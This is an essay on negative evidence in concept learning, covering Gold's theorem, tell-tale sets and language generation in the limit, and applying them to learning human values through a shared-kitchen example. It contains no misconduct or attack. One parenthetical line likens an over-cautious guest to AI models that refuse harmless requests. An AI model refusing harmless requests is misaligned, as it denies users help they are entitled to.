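# Negative evidence in concept learning and the learning of human values

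## Positive and negative evidence, and what it is to learn a value

Negative evidence is information about what does not belong to a concept, as when a parent tells a child that "goed" is not a word, or a manager tells a new employee that a certain joke was inappropriate. Positive evidence is information about what does belong, such as the correct sentences a child hears every day. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over how much a learner can learn from only one of the two. Most of that argument has been about grammar, and much of it began from the belief that children learn to speak despite hearing very little negative evidence.

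People also learn right and wrong partly from being told "no", and some researchers want to train AI systems in a similar way. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers of language models should ask people what is wrong with a response, rather than which of two responses is better, because errors form a finite list, while preferences are endless and change with context. Whether this could work depends on how much information a "no" carries and on what counts as having learned a value.

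### Concepts, cases and hypotheses

Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* treats a concept as a subset of a larger set, as birds are a subset of animals. Mitchell's worked example is the set of days on which a friend, Aldo, enjoys a water sport. Six attributes describe each day (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast). Sky has three possible values and the others have two each, which makes 96 possible days. Days on which Aldo enjoys the sport are positive examples of the concept, and all other days are negative examples.

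A hypothesis is one candidate for the concept, treated here as the set of cases it would include. "Sunny days" and "sunny days with a strong wind" are both hypotheses. The first is more general because it includes every day in the second and others too. Some pairs can't be ordered this way. For example, "sunny days with a strong wind" and "sunny days with cool water" overlap, but neither contains the other.

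If any set of days could be the concept, there would be 2^96 hypotheses, and evidence about some days would not bear on the rest. For every hypothesis that included an unseen day, another would match it on all the days seen so far but exclude the unseen one. Mitchell's learner considers only the 973 hypotheses that can be written as a list of required values. This restriction lets the learner generalise, but it is an assumption that the learner starts with, and it may be wrong.

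Mitchell also describes a cautious learner that starts from the narrowest hypothesis available and widens it only as far as each new positive example requires. This learner can ignore negative examples, provided that the true concept is among its candidates and no example is mislabelled. The difficulty arises for learners who generalize further than the examples require, as children sometimes do.

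### The child who says "goed"

MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, gives the standard example. A child hears many regular past tenses, infers that one adds "-ed" to the verb, and says "goed". Hearing another regular verb fits the rule, and even hearing "went" does not contradict it, since the child's grammar might contain both "went" and "goed". That grammar includes every correct sentence of English, plus some incorrect ones, so no correct sentence the child hears can show that the rule is too broad.

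Positive examples can expose a hypothesis that is too narrow, because one of them will eventually fall outside it, but no number of them can contradict a hypothesis that is too broad. This is the overgeneralisation problem, and E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that it extends to whole classes of languages. If a child assumes that every past tense is formed by adding "-ed", one negative example ("goed" is wrong) would be enough to refute the rule.

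Real children are in a better position than the illustration suggests. For *Errors of multiple exponence in child English* (2024), Hein, Driemel and colleagues collected 103,590 past-tense forms of common irregular verbs from recordings of children's speech, and 97.19% were correct. Errors like "goed" made up 1.71%, peaking at roughly 2% between the ages of 30 and 40 months and almost disappearing by 100 months. In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and colleagues found a similar median error rate, 2.5% among 83 children, and noticed that children use the correct forms for a long time before their first mistake. They propose that the child has stored "went" in memory and that remembering it blocks the regular "-ed" rule, so the child says "goed" when memory fails. If that is right, a child who says "goed" may have nothing to unlearn.

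Hearing "went" may also help a child drop "goed" without being corrected. Watkins (1987), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, reviews the linguist C. L. Baker's distinction between "benign" and "embarrassing" errors. "Goed" is benign because the child keeps hearing "went" instead, and a child who assumes that each meaning has one form will drop "goed". "John donated the museum a painting" is embarrassing. English allows both "gave a dish to Sam" and "gave Sam a dish", so a child who hears "donated a painting to the museum" has no reason to think the other order is wrong. Children do make errors of this kind, although Baker supposed they never did. Watkins cites Melissa Bowerman's records of her own children, one of whom said "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry" at two and a half. These errors make a stronger case for the overgeneralisation problem than "goed" does.

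### Direct and indirect negative evidence

Direct negative evidence is a response or statement that marks a particular case as wrong. Indirect negative evidence is the absence of a case where one would expect it if it belonged to the concept. A child who has heard "donate" hundreds of times, but never in the pattern "donated the museum a painting", has some reason to suspect that the pattern is wrong. If the child has heard the verb only twice, its absence from the pattern is very weak evidence, because the child would not yet expect to have heard it there.

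Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, call direct negative evidence "corrective" when it responds to a learner's error and "cautionary" when it comes without one. They point out that nobody claims children get cautionary evidence about grammar, because parents do not recite bad sentences to toddlers as a warning. Conduct seems to be different, since warnings are a familiar part of moral teaching and of law. A warning can also keep a learner from making a whole range of mistakes that corrections could only address one at a time. So even a settled answer to the long dispute over whether parents correct their children's grammar would not carry over directly to values.

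### A guest in a shared kitchen

Suppose a guest comes to stay for a few weeks in a house with a shared kitchen, and has to learn which food they may eat and which they must leave. On the first evening one housemate says "not Ana's yoghurt", and another adds "not the birthday cake". Ana eats the yoghurt before an early shift, and the house has planned a party around the cake. Both remarks reflect a value that neither housemate states, which is that you shouldn't take what someone is counting on.

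The cases in this example are acts of taking food, and the concept to learn is the set of acceptable ones. All the acts that the value rules out make up the forbidden set, whether or not anyone has mentioned them. The guest now knows two members of the forbidden set, and many hypotheses fit them. Perhaps the guest should not take anything sweet, anything with milk in it, or anything that belongs to one person in particular. Perhaps everything in the kitchen except the yoghurt and the cake is allowed. These hypotheses differ on whether the guest may take the rice in the cupboard, the two eggs that Ben is saving for breakfast, or a slice of cake on the morning after the party.

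The guest faces the same problem as the child. If the housemates mention only food that the guest may take, nothing they say will contradict the hypothesis that the guest may take everything. The opposite problem arises if they mention only food that the guest may not take. Everything they say is then consistent with the guest being allowed nothing, and a guest who believed this would go hungry without ever breaking a rule.

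### Prohibitions, corrections, comparisons and general rules

"Not Ana's yoghurt" is a prohibition, which marks an act, or a kind of act, as wrong without supplying an alternative. If a kitchen has ten foods and a guest has no prior idea of how they go together, there are 1,024 possible ways to divide them into allowed and forbidden. One prohibition cuts these to 512, and a second cuts them to 256. "Yes, have the rice" would also halve the number. A "yes" and a "no" are therefore equally informative as labels, but only the "yes" identifies something the guest can eat.

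A correction adds what should have happened instead, as in "not that yoghurt, have the one in the big tub". The learner can compare the negative example with the positive one, but may still miss the relevant difference. MacWhinney repeats a well-known exchange in which a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother replies that the right sentence is "Nobody likes me". After eight rounds the child says "Nobody don't likes me", having picked up the "s" and kept the double negative. Morgan and colleagues argue more generally that recasts, in which an adult repeats the child's meaning in the correct form, don't show why the error was an error or how far the correction should extend. A child who hears an adult put "the" in front of "sun" must still work out whether all nouns need an article, or only singular ones, or only nouns for things one can count. Similarly, the guest can't tell whether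 the big tub is available because the house shares it or because somebody has already opened it.

A comparison, such as "I'd rather you had the rice than the eggs", ranks one act above another without showing whether either is acceptable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a precise account of this for robots that learn from people. It treats each piece of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options, and assumes the person chose that option because it scores at least about as well as the others on a reward function *r*. This function gives each possible behaviour a numerical score, and the robot is trying to infer it. In the simplest version, where the person always chooses the best option, preferring rice to eggs shows only that *r*(rice) ≥ *r*(eggs). A demonstration is more informative, because the person could have done many other things, and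 the demonstrated behaviour must score at least as well as all of them.

In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The robot learns that the person doesn't want it on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. If the person had demonstrated that path instead, the robot would have learned about the goal too, because the paths the person didn't take would have included some that never reached it. The robotics paper *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends using both methods, starting with demonstrations to get a broad, rough picture of what the person wants and then using comparisons to settle particular doubts.

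In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, switching the robot off is the closest thing to a bare prohibition. They read this as a comparison too, in which the person prefers the robot stopping to whatever it was about to do. On that reading, "not the yoghurt" means that eating the yoghurt is worse than going without. It leaves open how bad eating the yoghurt is and what would be better than either option.

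The housemates could also state a general rule, such as "don't take anything with a name on it". This is also a prohibition, but it covers many acts, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares a father who tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church with one who takes off his own and says that this is the way to behave. The first father names the relevant feature, while the second leaves his son to guess which parts of the example count, such as which hand he uses or whether the hat goes under the seat.

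Hart goes on to argue that rules also leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars and buses, but its makers may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Until someone decides how much quiet to give up for the children's pleasure, the rule doesn't settle whether the toy is allowed. In the kitchen, the rule about names is unclear when the name on the jar belongs to someone who moved out last year. The rule can also be clear but fail to serve its purpose, since it lets the guest eat the unlabelled birthday cake.

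### Three senses of learning a value

In the least demanding sense, the guest has learned a value if they can tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. This is concept learning as Mitchell defines it. A guest who has memorised a list can sort the foods on it, so the test is whether they can also sort new foods.

Ranking options is a different skill from sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the guest is hungry at midnight and finds only the yoghurt, the cake and Ben's two eggs in the fridge. Knowing that all three are off limits doesn't help the guest decide which would be the least bad to take and replace in the morning. A person can also rank without being able to sort. Amartya Sen makes a related point about justice. He holds, as Valentini reports, that people can compare two societies for justice without a picture of the perfectly just one, and that having such a picture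 would not be enough to settle the comparison. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* recounts his analogy that one can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without any idea of the perfect picture. Sen is discussing the ideal rather than the merely acceptable, but something similar seems true in the kitchen. The guest may be sure that taking one egg from a full dozen is better than taking the last one, but not know whether either is allowed.

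The most demanding sense is grasping the reason behind the sorting. A guest who understands that Ana is counting on the yoghurt can work out that it becomes free to take once she has gone away for a month and it is about to spoil. The same guest will leave an unlabelled pan of soup alone after hearing that Ben made it for tomorrow's lunch. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate achievement. Alison Hills distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge and takes it to consist of several abilities, including giving and following moral explanations. Paulina Sliwa replies, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A guest who knows what to leave alone but cannot explain it to the next guest would, on Hills's view,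 lack understanding to that extent, while on Sliwa's view the inability need not count against the guest in that way.

### The question in terms of the guest

Could the guest learn the housemates' value just from being told "not this" and "not that"? Or must someone also say "help yourself to the rice", or let the guest watch the household cook and eat?

Cheng is hopeful about the sorting, at least for machines, although he concedes that qualities such as helpfulness and tone may be hard to teach this way. Each prohibition permanently removes some options, so whatever remains after enough of them should be roughly acceptable. That is plausible in a kitchen with a fixed stock of food, where the guest might need only a dozen warnings. But people go shopping and change their plans, and an egg that anyone could eat on Monday is Ben's breakfast on Tuesday. The housemates can finish teaching the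 guest a list of foods, but if the guest has to learn who is counting on what, they may have to keep saying "no" for as long as the guest stays, unless the guest comes to understand the reason.

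## What can be learned from examples of only one kind

A guest who keeps hearing "no" may already have learned the rule, so that each new prohibition only repeats what they know. E. Mark Gold's 1967 definition of successful learning allows for this. Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of examples and, after each one, names a hypothesis from a fixed list. It has identified the concept in the limit if, after finitely many examples, it names the correct hypothesis and never changes its answer again.

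The list may be infinite, provided that every hypothesis on it is numbered and the learner can check whether any given case belongs to any given hypothesis. Nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, note that the learner generally cannot tell whether it has reached its final answer. They also point out that any single concept is trivial to identify, because a learner that always gives that concept as its answer will succeed. Gold therefore asked whether one learner could succeed on a class of concepts, whichever concept in the class was the true one.

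### Positive examples and labelled examples

Gold compared two ways of presenting a concept. A "text" contains only positive examples. Every member of the concept appears at least once, in any order and with any number of repetitions. An "informant" presents every possible case, labeled as a member or non-member.

With an informant, a learner can succeed on every list of hypotheses by always naming the first one that fits all the labels so far. Suppose the true hypothesis is 40th on the list. Each of the 39 before it is wrong about at least one case, and the learner discards it once that case appears with its label. After finitely many examples, the learner has discarded all 39 and names the 40th from then on, because no label will contradict it.

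With a text, the same method has an overgeneralisation problem. If a hypothesis that is too broad comes before the correct one in the list, the learner will never reject it. Putting smaller hypotheses first solves this for some classes, but Gold proved that no ordering or other method works for others.

### Gold's theorem

According to the theorem, no learner can identify every member of a class from positive examples alone if the class contains all the finite sets of cases and at least one infinite set. To see why, let the infinite set be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that some learner could do it. A teacher can defeat this learner as follows.

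1. The teacher shows the number 1 over and over. This is a proper text for the set {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}.
2. When it does, the teacher switches to showing 2 over and over. The whole sequence is now a text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. The teacher moves on to 3, then to 4, each time waiting until the learner has guessed the finite set of numbers shown so far.
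4. If this goes on for ever, every whole number appears, so the sequence is a text for the infinite set. But the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely many times, so it has never settled on the infinite one.

The learner could avoid this at any stage by refusing to guess the finite set. The teacher would then keep repeating the same number, and the learner would fail to identify that finite set instead.

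A learner can learn the class of all finite sets from positive examples alone by always guessing exactly the set of examples it has seen. Adding a single infinite set to the class makes it unlearnable. Many familiar classes, such as the regular languages (the sets of strings that the simplest kind of pattern-matching machine can recognise), contain all the finite sets and some infinite ones, so they are unlearnable too.

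Some classes that contain no finite sets also can't be learned from positive examples alone. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, use a class containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. The teacher holds back one number until the learner guesses that it is the missing one, then shows it and does the same with another number that has not yet appeared. The learner could learn this class if it were allowed two guesses at a time. One guess would always be "all the integers", and the other would be "all except the first one I haven't seen", going through the integers in some fixed order. One of the two would eventually be right and stay right, although the learner would not know which. If up to two integers may be missing, two guesses are no longer enough.

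Johnson (2004) describes how people have long used Gold's theorem to argue that children are born with knowledge specific to language. They argue that if nobody corrects a child whose grammar allows too many sentences, something in the child must prevent it from adopting such a grammar. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. A child who learns from positive examples alone might be choosing from a restricted class of grammars, whatever the source of the restriction. The child might also never meet a teacher as unhelpful as the one in the proof, might be able to use how often different sentences occur, or might learn the language only approximately.

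### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Every hypothesis *L* in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite subset *T* of *L* such that no other hypothesis in the class contains *T* and lies inside *L*. A learner that has seen all of *T* can adopt *L* without the risk that the truth is a smaller set inside it.

The learner names the first hypothesis on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. The true hypothesis qualifies once its tell-tale has appeared. If an earlier hypothesis leaves out part of the true concept, an example it does not contain will eventually rule it out. An earlier hypothesis that is too large will never qualify, because its tell-tale must include some case outside the true concept (otherwise the true concept would be a smaller set containing the whole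 tell-tale), and that case never appears. The learner therefore eventually settles on the true hypothesis.

A computer can follow this method only if it has a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale, though the procedure doesn't have to indicate when a list is complete. Lange and colleagues add that where tell-tales exist but no program can list them, a learner can still reach a point after which all its guesses are correct, although it may keep switching forever between different descriptions of the same set.

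Gold's class fails the test because the infinite set has no tell-tale. Any finite set *T* of whole numbers is itself a member of the class and is smaller than the infinite set.

One class that can be learned from positive examples alone consists of the sets of multiples of *i*, for each positive whole number *i*: {1, 2, 3, ...}, {2, 4, 6, ...}, {3, 6, 9, ...}, and so on. All of these sets are infinite, and many lie inside others, but the learner can avoid guessing too large a set by taking *i* to be the greatest common divisor of the examples it has seen. If the true set is the multiples of 6 and the examples begin 36, 24, 18, 30, the guess is first 36, then 12, then 6. It stays at 6 because every later example is also a multiple of 6. In general, the guess never increases and is always a multiple of the true *i*. Once *i* itself appears in the text, the guess must also divide *i*, so it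 equals *i*.

The tell-tale of the multiples of *i* is the single number *i*. Any set in the class that contains *i* consists of the multiples of some divisor of *i*, so it contains all the multiples of *i*. The class also has what Angluin called finite thickness, which means that any one case belongs to only finitely many of its sets. If the first example is 12, the learner knows that the true *i* is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. In Gold's class, by contrast, a first example of 12 leaves infinitely many hypotheses possible.

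Mitchell's cautious learner, which never guesses more than the examples require, does not succeed on every class that passes Angluin's test. This caution, which linguists have proposed as the "subset principle", works for the multiples of *i* but fails for a class that Lange and Zeugmann found. To identify the sets in that class from positive examples, a learner must sometimes guess a set that is too large and later withdraw the guess, even though no example has contradicted it.

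### The same theorem for prohibitions

Gold's theorem applies to sets regardless of what membership in them means. Suppose the housemates only ever say "not that", that they are always right, and that every forbidden act eventually comes up. Their prohibitions are then a text for the forbidden set. Working out the exact boundary of that set from them would mean identifying it from examples of its members, which Gold showed to be impossible for some classes of sets.

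In a kitchen with an endless supply of new food, the forbidden set might be a finite list or everything sweet. A guest hears "not the cake", then "not the honey", then "not the jam". If they conclude that only a short list of items is forbidden, the next prohibition may be another sweet thing, and so may the one after that. If they conclude that everything sweet is forbidden, but the true list ends with the jam, no later prohibition will correct them. When the possible forbidden sets include "everything sweet" and every finite list, no way of drawing conclusions succeeds in all these cases.

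Examples of what is prohibited can be enough when the class of possible rules is easier to learn. Suppose a council bans parking on a street on every *i*-th day, counting from the start of the year, and a driver learns about the ban only from parking tickets. Tickets on days 36, 24 and 18 show that *i* divides 6, their greatest common divisor. If tickets for all the other banned days eventually arrive, the greatest common divisor of the ticketed days will settle at *i*, and the driver will have the exact rule without ever being told which days parking is allowed.

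Whether a learner needs to hear "yes" or "no" can therefore depend on whether the allowed set or the forbidden set has a simple structure. If the forbidden set is always some finite list and everything else is allowed, prohibitions identify it. The guest assumes that the prohibitions heard so far are the complete list, and is eventually right. Permissions would not be enough, because the possible allowed sets would include "everything" and "everything except this one item", and Charikar and colleagues' teacher could keep the guest guessing for ever. If the household instead allows only a finite list of foods and forbids all others, permissions identify the list and prohibitions do not. If Cheng's premise that errors form a finite list is true, a learner can in principle find the exact boundary from prohibitions alone. If the errors might also be endless, Gold's theorem rules this out.

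### Acting acceptably without finding the boundary

A guest may only want to stop taking things they shouldn't, rather than learn the exact boundary. That goal is much easier to achieve, and the argument for this is only a few lines long.

Let *F*₁, *F*₂, *F*₃ and so on be the candidates for the forbidden set, and let *F* be the true one. The guest always adopts the first candidate on the list that contains every act the housemates have forbidden so far, and does only things outside it. We assume that *F* is on the list, that the housemates eventually name every forbidden act and never forbid an acceptable one, that every candidate leaves at least one act allowed, and that mistakes along the way do not count.

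1. Suppose *F* is at position *n*. Since *F* contains every prohibition that anyone will ever utter, the guest never has a reason to go beyond position *n*.
2. The guest never goes back to an earlier hypothesis, because a hypothesis that has left out one prohibition has failed for good. So the guest changes hypothesis at most *n* − 1 times and then settles on one, *F*ₘ, at or before position *n*.
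3. *F*ₘ contains all of *F*. If a forbidden act lay outside *F*ₘ, one of the housemates would eventually name it, and the guest would have to move on.
4. Any act outside *F*ₘ is therefore outside *F* too, which makes it acceptable. By assumption there is at least one such act, and the guest can find it by checking acts one by one.

Suppose the guest's list begins with "anything with a name on it", then "anything sweet", then "everything except the rice", and that the true rule, "anything someone is counting on", is fourth. Ana's sweet yoghurt has her name on it, so the guest keeps the first hypothesis. The unlabelled birthday cake rules out that hypothesis, and Ben's eggs rule out the second. The guest moves on to "everything except the rice". As long as nobody is counting on the rice, the housemates will never forbid it, so no later prohibition will contradict this hypothesis.

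This guest behaves perfectly well from then on, but eats rice at every meal and never finds out that the bread and the lentils were also allowed. (AI models that refuse harmless requests may have a similar fault.) If the guest saw someone take bread with everyone's approval, that one positive example would make them give up the third hypothesis for the true one.

The method works for prohibitions because too large a hypothesis about what is forbidden only leads to missed opportunities. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the same method for a learner that sees only positive examples and has to produce new ones. The learner goes down its list of hypotheses and generates from each until an example contradicts it. It may get stuck on a hypothesis that is larger than the true concept, and then some of what it produces will be wrong. Too large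 a hypothesis about what is allowed leads to errors in the same way.

The first assumption is stronger than it needs to be. The derivation still holds if *F* itself is missing from the list, provided that some hypothesis on the list contains *F* and leaves something allowed. But this means the result can hold even for a guest who learns nothing. A guest who was certain from the start that the rice was allowed could put "everything except the rice" at the top of the list, never make a mistake, and learn nothing from anybody. Prohibitions are informative for a guest who starts with permissive hypotheses and has to give them up. That guest will make more mistakes but may end up able to eat more.

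The assumption that the housemates name every forbidden act is harder to relax. If they never think to mention Ben's eggs, the guest may settle on "anything sweet" and take the eggs every morning. It would be enough for the housemates to correct each mistake instead, since the guest would then hear about the eggs after taking them once.

### Producing new cases from positive examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves a similar result for positive examples, although the proof takes more work. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wanted to explain how a language model can produce new, valid sentences after seeing only a finite sample of a language. They keep Gold's text and his unhelpful teacher, but the learner now has to produce a string after each example instead of naming the language. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it produces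 belongs to the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every list of candidate languages, as long as every language on the list is infinite, so that the learner cannot run out of new strings.

The learner tries to choose a hypothesis small enough to lie inside the true language. After *t* examples, it looks at the first *t* hypotheses on the list and crosses out those that an example has contradicted. It then marks each remaining hypothesis that lies inside all the remaining ones above it, and produces a new string from the last one marked. After enough examples, the only hypotheses left above the true language are sets that contain it, so the learner marks the true language. The last marked hypothesis is then either the true language or a later one that lies inside it, so any string from it is valid.

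For example, suppose that the candidates are again the multiples of *i*, in order, and that the true set is the even numbers. The teacher has shown 12 several times, then 24 and 36, which is enough examples for the learner to consider the first twelve hypotheses. The surviving ones are the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The multiples of 12 lie inside all the others, so the learner produces 48, which is correct, although it does not know that 2 and 10 would also have been correct. In this sketch the learner has to know when one infinite set lies inside another, which a program cannot always find out by checking individual strings. The full algorithm avoids this requirement and checks only individual strings.

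Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a trade-off between validity and breadth. At first, the learner may produce strings from too large a set, much as a language model may produce false statements. Later, it may have to draw on sparser and sparser parts of the true language, which they compare to a model whose outputs become too similar. A learner that hears only prohibitions can be in the same position. If every hypothesis on the guest's list allows infinitely many acts, the guest can keep finding new acceptable acts forever, but they may all be similar acts involving rice.

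### Detecting mistakes

Producing acceptable cases is easier than checking someone else's. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that is given true statements and can check whether a language model would produce any particular statement. The detector must decide whether everything the model produces is true. It may revise its verdict, but from some point on the verdict must be correct. They prove that a detector can do this for a class of possible truths exactly when a learner can identify every member of that class from positive examples, so for most classes no detector exists.

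Detection is as hard as identification because a learner with a working detector could use it to identify the truth. The learner could take each hypothesis on its list in turn, treat it as the output of a language model, and use the detector to check whether it contained anything false. The detector would eventually flag any hypothesis that was too large, and an example would eventually contradict any that left out something true. The first hypothesis to pass both tests would be the truth.

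With labelled examples, the task becomes possible for every class. The detector reports that the model makes no mistakes until it sees a statement that is labelled "false" and that the model would produce. From then on, it reports that the model makes mistakes. If the model produces a false statement, that statement eventually appears among the examples with its label.

The method Karbasi and colleagues describe uses only negative examples, although they present their result as one about having both kinds. It needs only a stream of prohibitions in which every forbidden act eventually appears. A housemate who knew only what the others had forbidden could therefore tell, in the limit, whether the guest's habits included anything wrong, without being able to say exactly which foods were allowed.

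They also take the result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The result does give a reason to collect examples of errors, but the detector in the proof relies on a stream of examples that eventually includes every false statement, labelled as false. No company could collect such data, and the theorem does not establish how well a detector would do with a few hundred thousand labelled errors.

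### Producing good cases while avoiding harmful ones

Positive examples can allow a learner to generate, and prohibitions can allow it to avoid what is forbidden. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) shows that whether a learner with both does at least as well depends on the details. In the paper's set-up, a teacher secretly picks a target language *K* from one list of infinite candidate languages and a harmful language *H* from another. At each step the teacher shows a string labelled 1 if it comes from *K* or 0 if it comes from *H*, and every member of each language eventually appears. The two languages may overlap, and a string in both will eventually appear with both labels.

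The learner has to produce safe strings, meaning strings that belong to *K* but not to *H*. If there are infinitely many, then from some point on everything it produces must be safe and new. If there are only finitely many, or none, then from some point on it must always output a special symbol, ⊥, to show that it declines to produce a string. The learner gets no feedback on its outputs.

The labels in this game carry less information than an informant's. The label 1 only means that a string is in *K*, and the teacher may later show that the same string is harmful. Similarly, a housemate might tell the guest "yes, that's food" and only mention a week later that Ana was saving it. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that identifying the safe language is impossible in general, and argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification in Gold's sense.

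A simplified version of one of their arguments shows the difficulty. Suppose a larder has infinitely many shelves, each holding infinitely many jars. The target language is the set of all the jars. The harmful set is either all the jars or all except those on one shelf.

The teacher begins by taking jars from every shelf but the first and labelling them harmful. If only the first shelf is safe, the learner must eventually offer a jar from it. When it does, the teacher labels that jar harmful, along with the first jar in the larder (in some fixed order) that does not yet have the label. Only finitely many jars have the label so far, so some shelf is still untouched, and the teacher carries on as if that shelf were the safe one. The learner must eventually offer a jar from there, and the teacher does the same again.

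If this continues forever, every jar ends up labelled harmful. The learner should have settled on ⊥, since no jar was safe, but it kept offering jars. If at some stage it stops offering jars from the shelf the teacher is sparing, the teacher leaves that shelf alone, and the learner fails because it has infinitely many safe jars to choose from and does not offer them. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that a learner can fail in this way even if it can ask, for any two candidate languages, whether the first contains anything that the second does not.

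The guest in the earlier derivation avoided this problem because every hypothesis on the list left something allowed. That assumption fails if the list includes the hypothesis that everything is harmful, and the rule about ⊥ requires the learner to find out whether that hypothesis is true. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation becomes possible again if every pairing of a target with a harmful language leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner uses a small candidate for *K*, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's does, and a large candidate for *H*, as the guest does.

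Their comparison with identification holds in general, since no method of safe generation works for every pair of lists, but it does not hold for every class. One class from Charikar and colleagues contains the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. If both lists come from this class, there is never more than one safe number. A learner that always output ⊥ would therefore meet the definition of safe generation, even though no learner can identify the class.

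Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that defining harm too broadly can by itself make the task impossible, while narrow definitions may be manageable. For instance, if only finitely many members of *K* are harmful, the teacher will eventually have labelled all of them, and any member the learner has not yet seen will then be safe.

### How long it takes and how many mistakes it allows

Results "in the limit" guarantee success after some finite time, but they set no bound on that time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. A learner can identify the right one in the limit by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears. But no fixed number of examples is enough, because the teacher can show any finite number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

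Generation does better here, since any string of even length is a correct answer under both hypotheses. More generally, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of infinite languages, a learner can generate correctly after some fixed number of distinct examples, whichever language is the true one. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) extends this guarantee to learners that must respond to prompts or that receive feedback. For infinite lists there may be no such number. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) point out in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that the time at which the learner starts to succeed can depend on both the true language and the order of the examples.

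*Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) studies finite lists of context-free languages, a standard class that includes nested structures such as balanced brackets. It proves that although there is an upper limit on how many examples the learner will need, no program can calculate that limit from the descriptions of the languages. For some simpler classes the limit can be calculated, but it grows exponentially.

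The same applies to prohibitions. Suppose the council bans parking either on all even dates or only on dates divisible by 4, and all the tickets so far are for dates divisible by 4. No fixed number of such tickets is enough for the driver to work out which rule is in force, but the driver can still park on odd dates without risk. With a finite list of hypotheses, a learner can avoid mistakes if there is some act that none of them forbids. With an infinite list there may be no such act, and the learner has to risk mistakes by trying one hypothesis after another.

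These definitions also put no limit on the number of mistakes. In the derivation about the guest, the *n* − 1 in the second step limits how often the guest changes hypothesis, but the guest may do many forbidden things under one wrong hypothesis before anyone mentions them. If the housemates correct every mistake as it happens, the guest makes at most *n* − 1 mistakes in total, because each correction rules out the hypothesis that the guest was acting on. That limit is reassuring if the true rule is fourth on the list and the mistakes involve yoghurt, but much less so if the rule is ten-thousandth, or if the first mistake is to give food containing nuts to someone with a severe allergy.

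## When the absence of examples counts as evidence

Gold's learner has to succeed even when a teacher orders the examples to mislead it, so it can conclude nothing from how often a case appears or how long it is absent. Parents don't choose their sentences to mislead their children. A learner that makes assumptions about how likely each example was can therefore treat a long absence as indirect negative evidence. But it loses Gold's guarantee, because an unlucky run of examples can still mislead it.

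### The size principle

Suppose the shared kitchen holds 100 foods, and the guest is considering a narrow hypothesis, that guests may eat only the ten foods on the bottom shelf, and a broad one, that they may eat everything. Most households share their food, so the guest initially considers the broad hypothesis 50 times as likely as the narrow one. Each evening a housemate leaves out a snack, picked at random from the foods guests may eat. On the first three evenings, the snack comes from the bottom shelf.

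If a hypothesis contains *s* foods and each is equally likely to be picked, the probability of any particular food in it is 1/*s*. The probability of *n* particular foods, picked independently, is (1/*s*)^*n*. (If even one of them lies outside the hypothesis, the probability is zero.) For the three snacks this gives:

- narrow hypothesis: (1/10)³ = 1/1,000
- broad hypothesis: (1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000

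The snacks are 1,000 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the guest should multiply the prior odds by this ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 50 for the narrow hypothesis become 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

This is the size principle: examples drawn from a concept favour the smallest hypothesis that contains them, and more strongly as they accumulate. After one snack, the odds still favour the broad hypothesis by 5 to 1. After two, they favour the narrow one by 2 to 1, and a fourth snack from the bottom shelf would raise that to 200 to 1. The broad hypothesis becomes less likely because 90 of the foods it allows have never turned up, even though nothing the guest has seen contradicts it.

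Now suppose the guest picks the foods. The bottom shelf is the easiest to reach, so on three evenings the guest takes something from it, asks "may I have this?", and hears "yes". Under both hypotheses, the answer would be "yes" each time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 50. The guest has the same three positive examples as before, but the other 90 foods are now missing from the examples because of the guest's own choices.

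A sampling assumption is the learner's belief about how the examples were chosen. Under "strong sampling" the examples come from the concept itself, while under "weak sampling" they are chosen independently of the concept and then labeled. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when they know that strong sampling applies, but even then not consistently.

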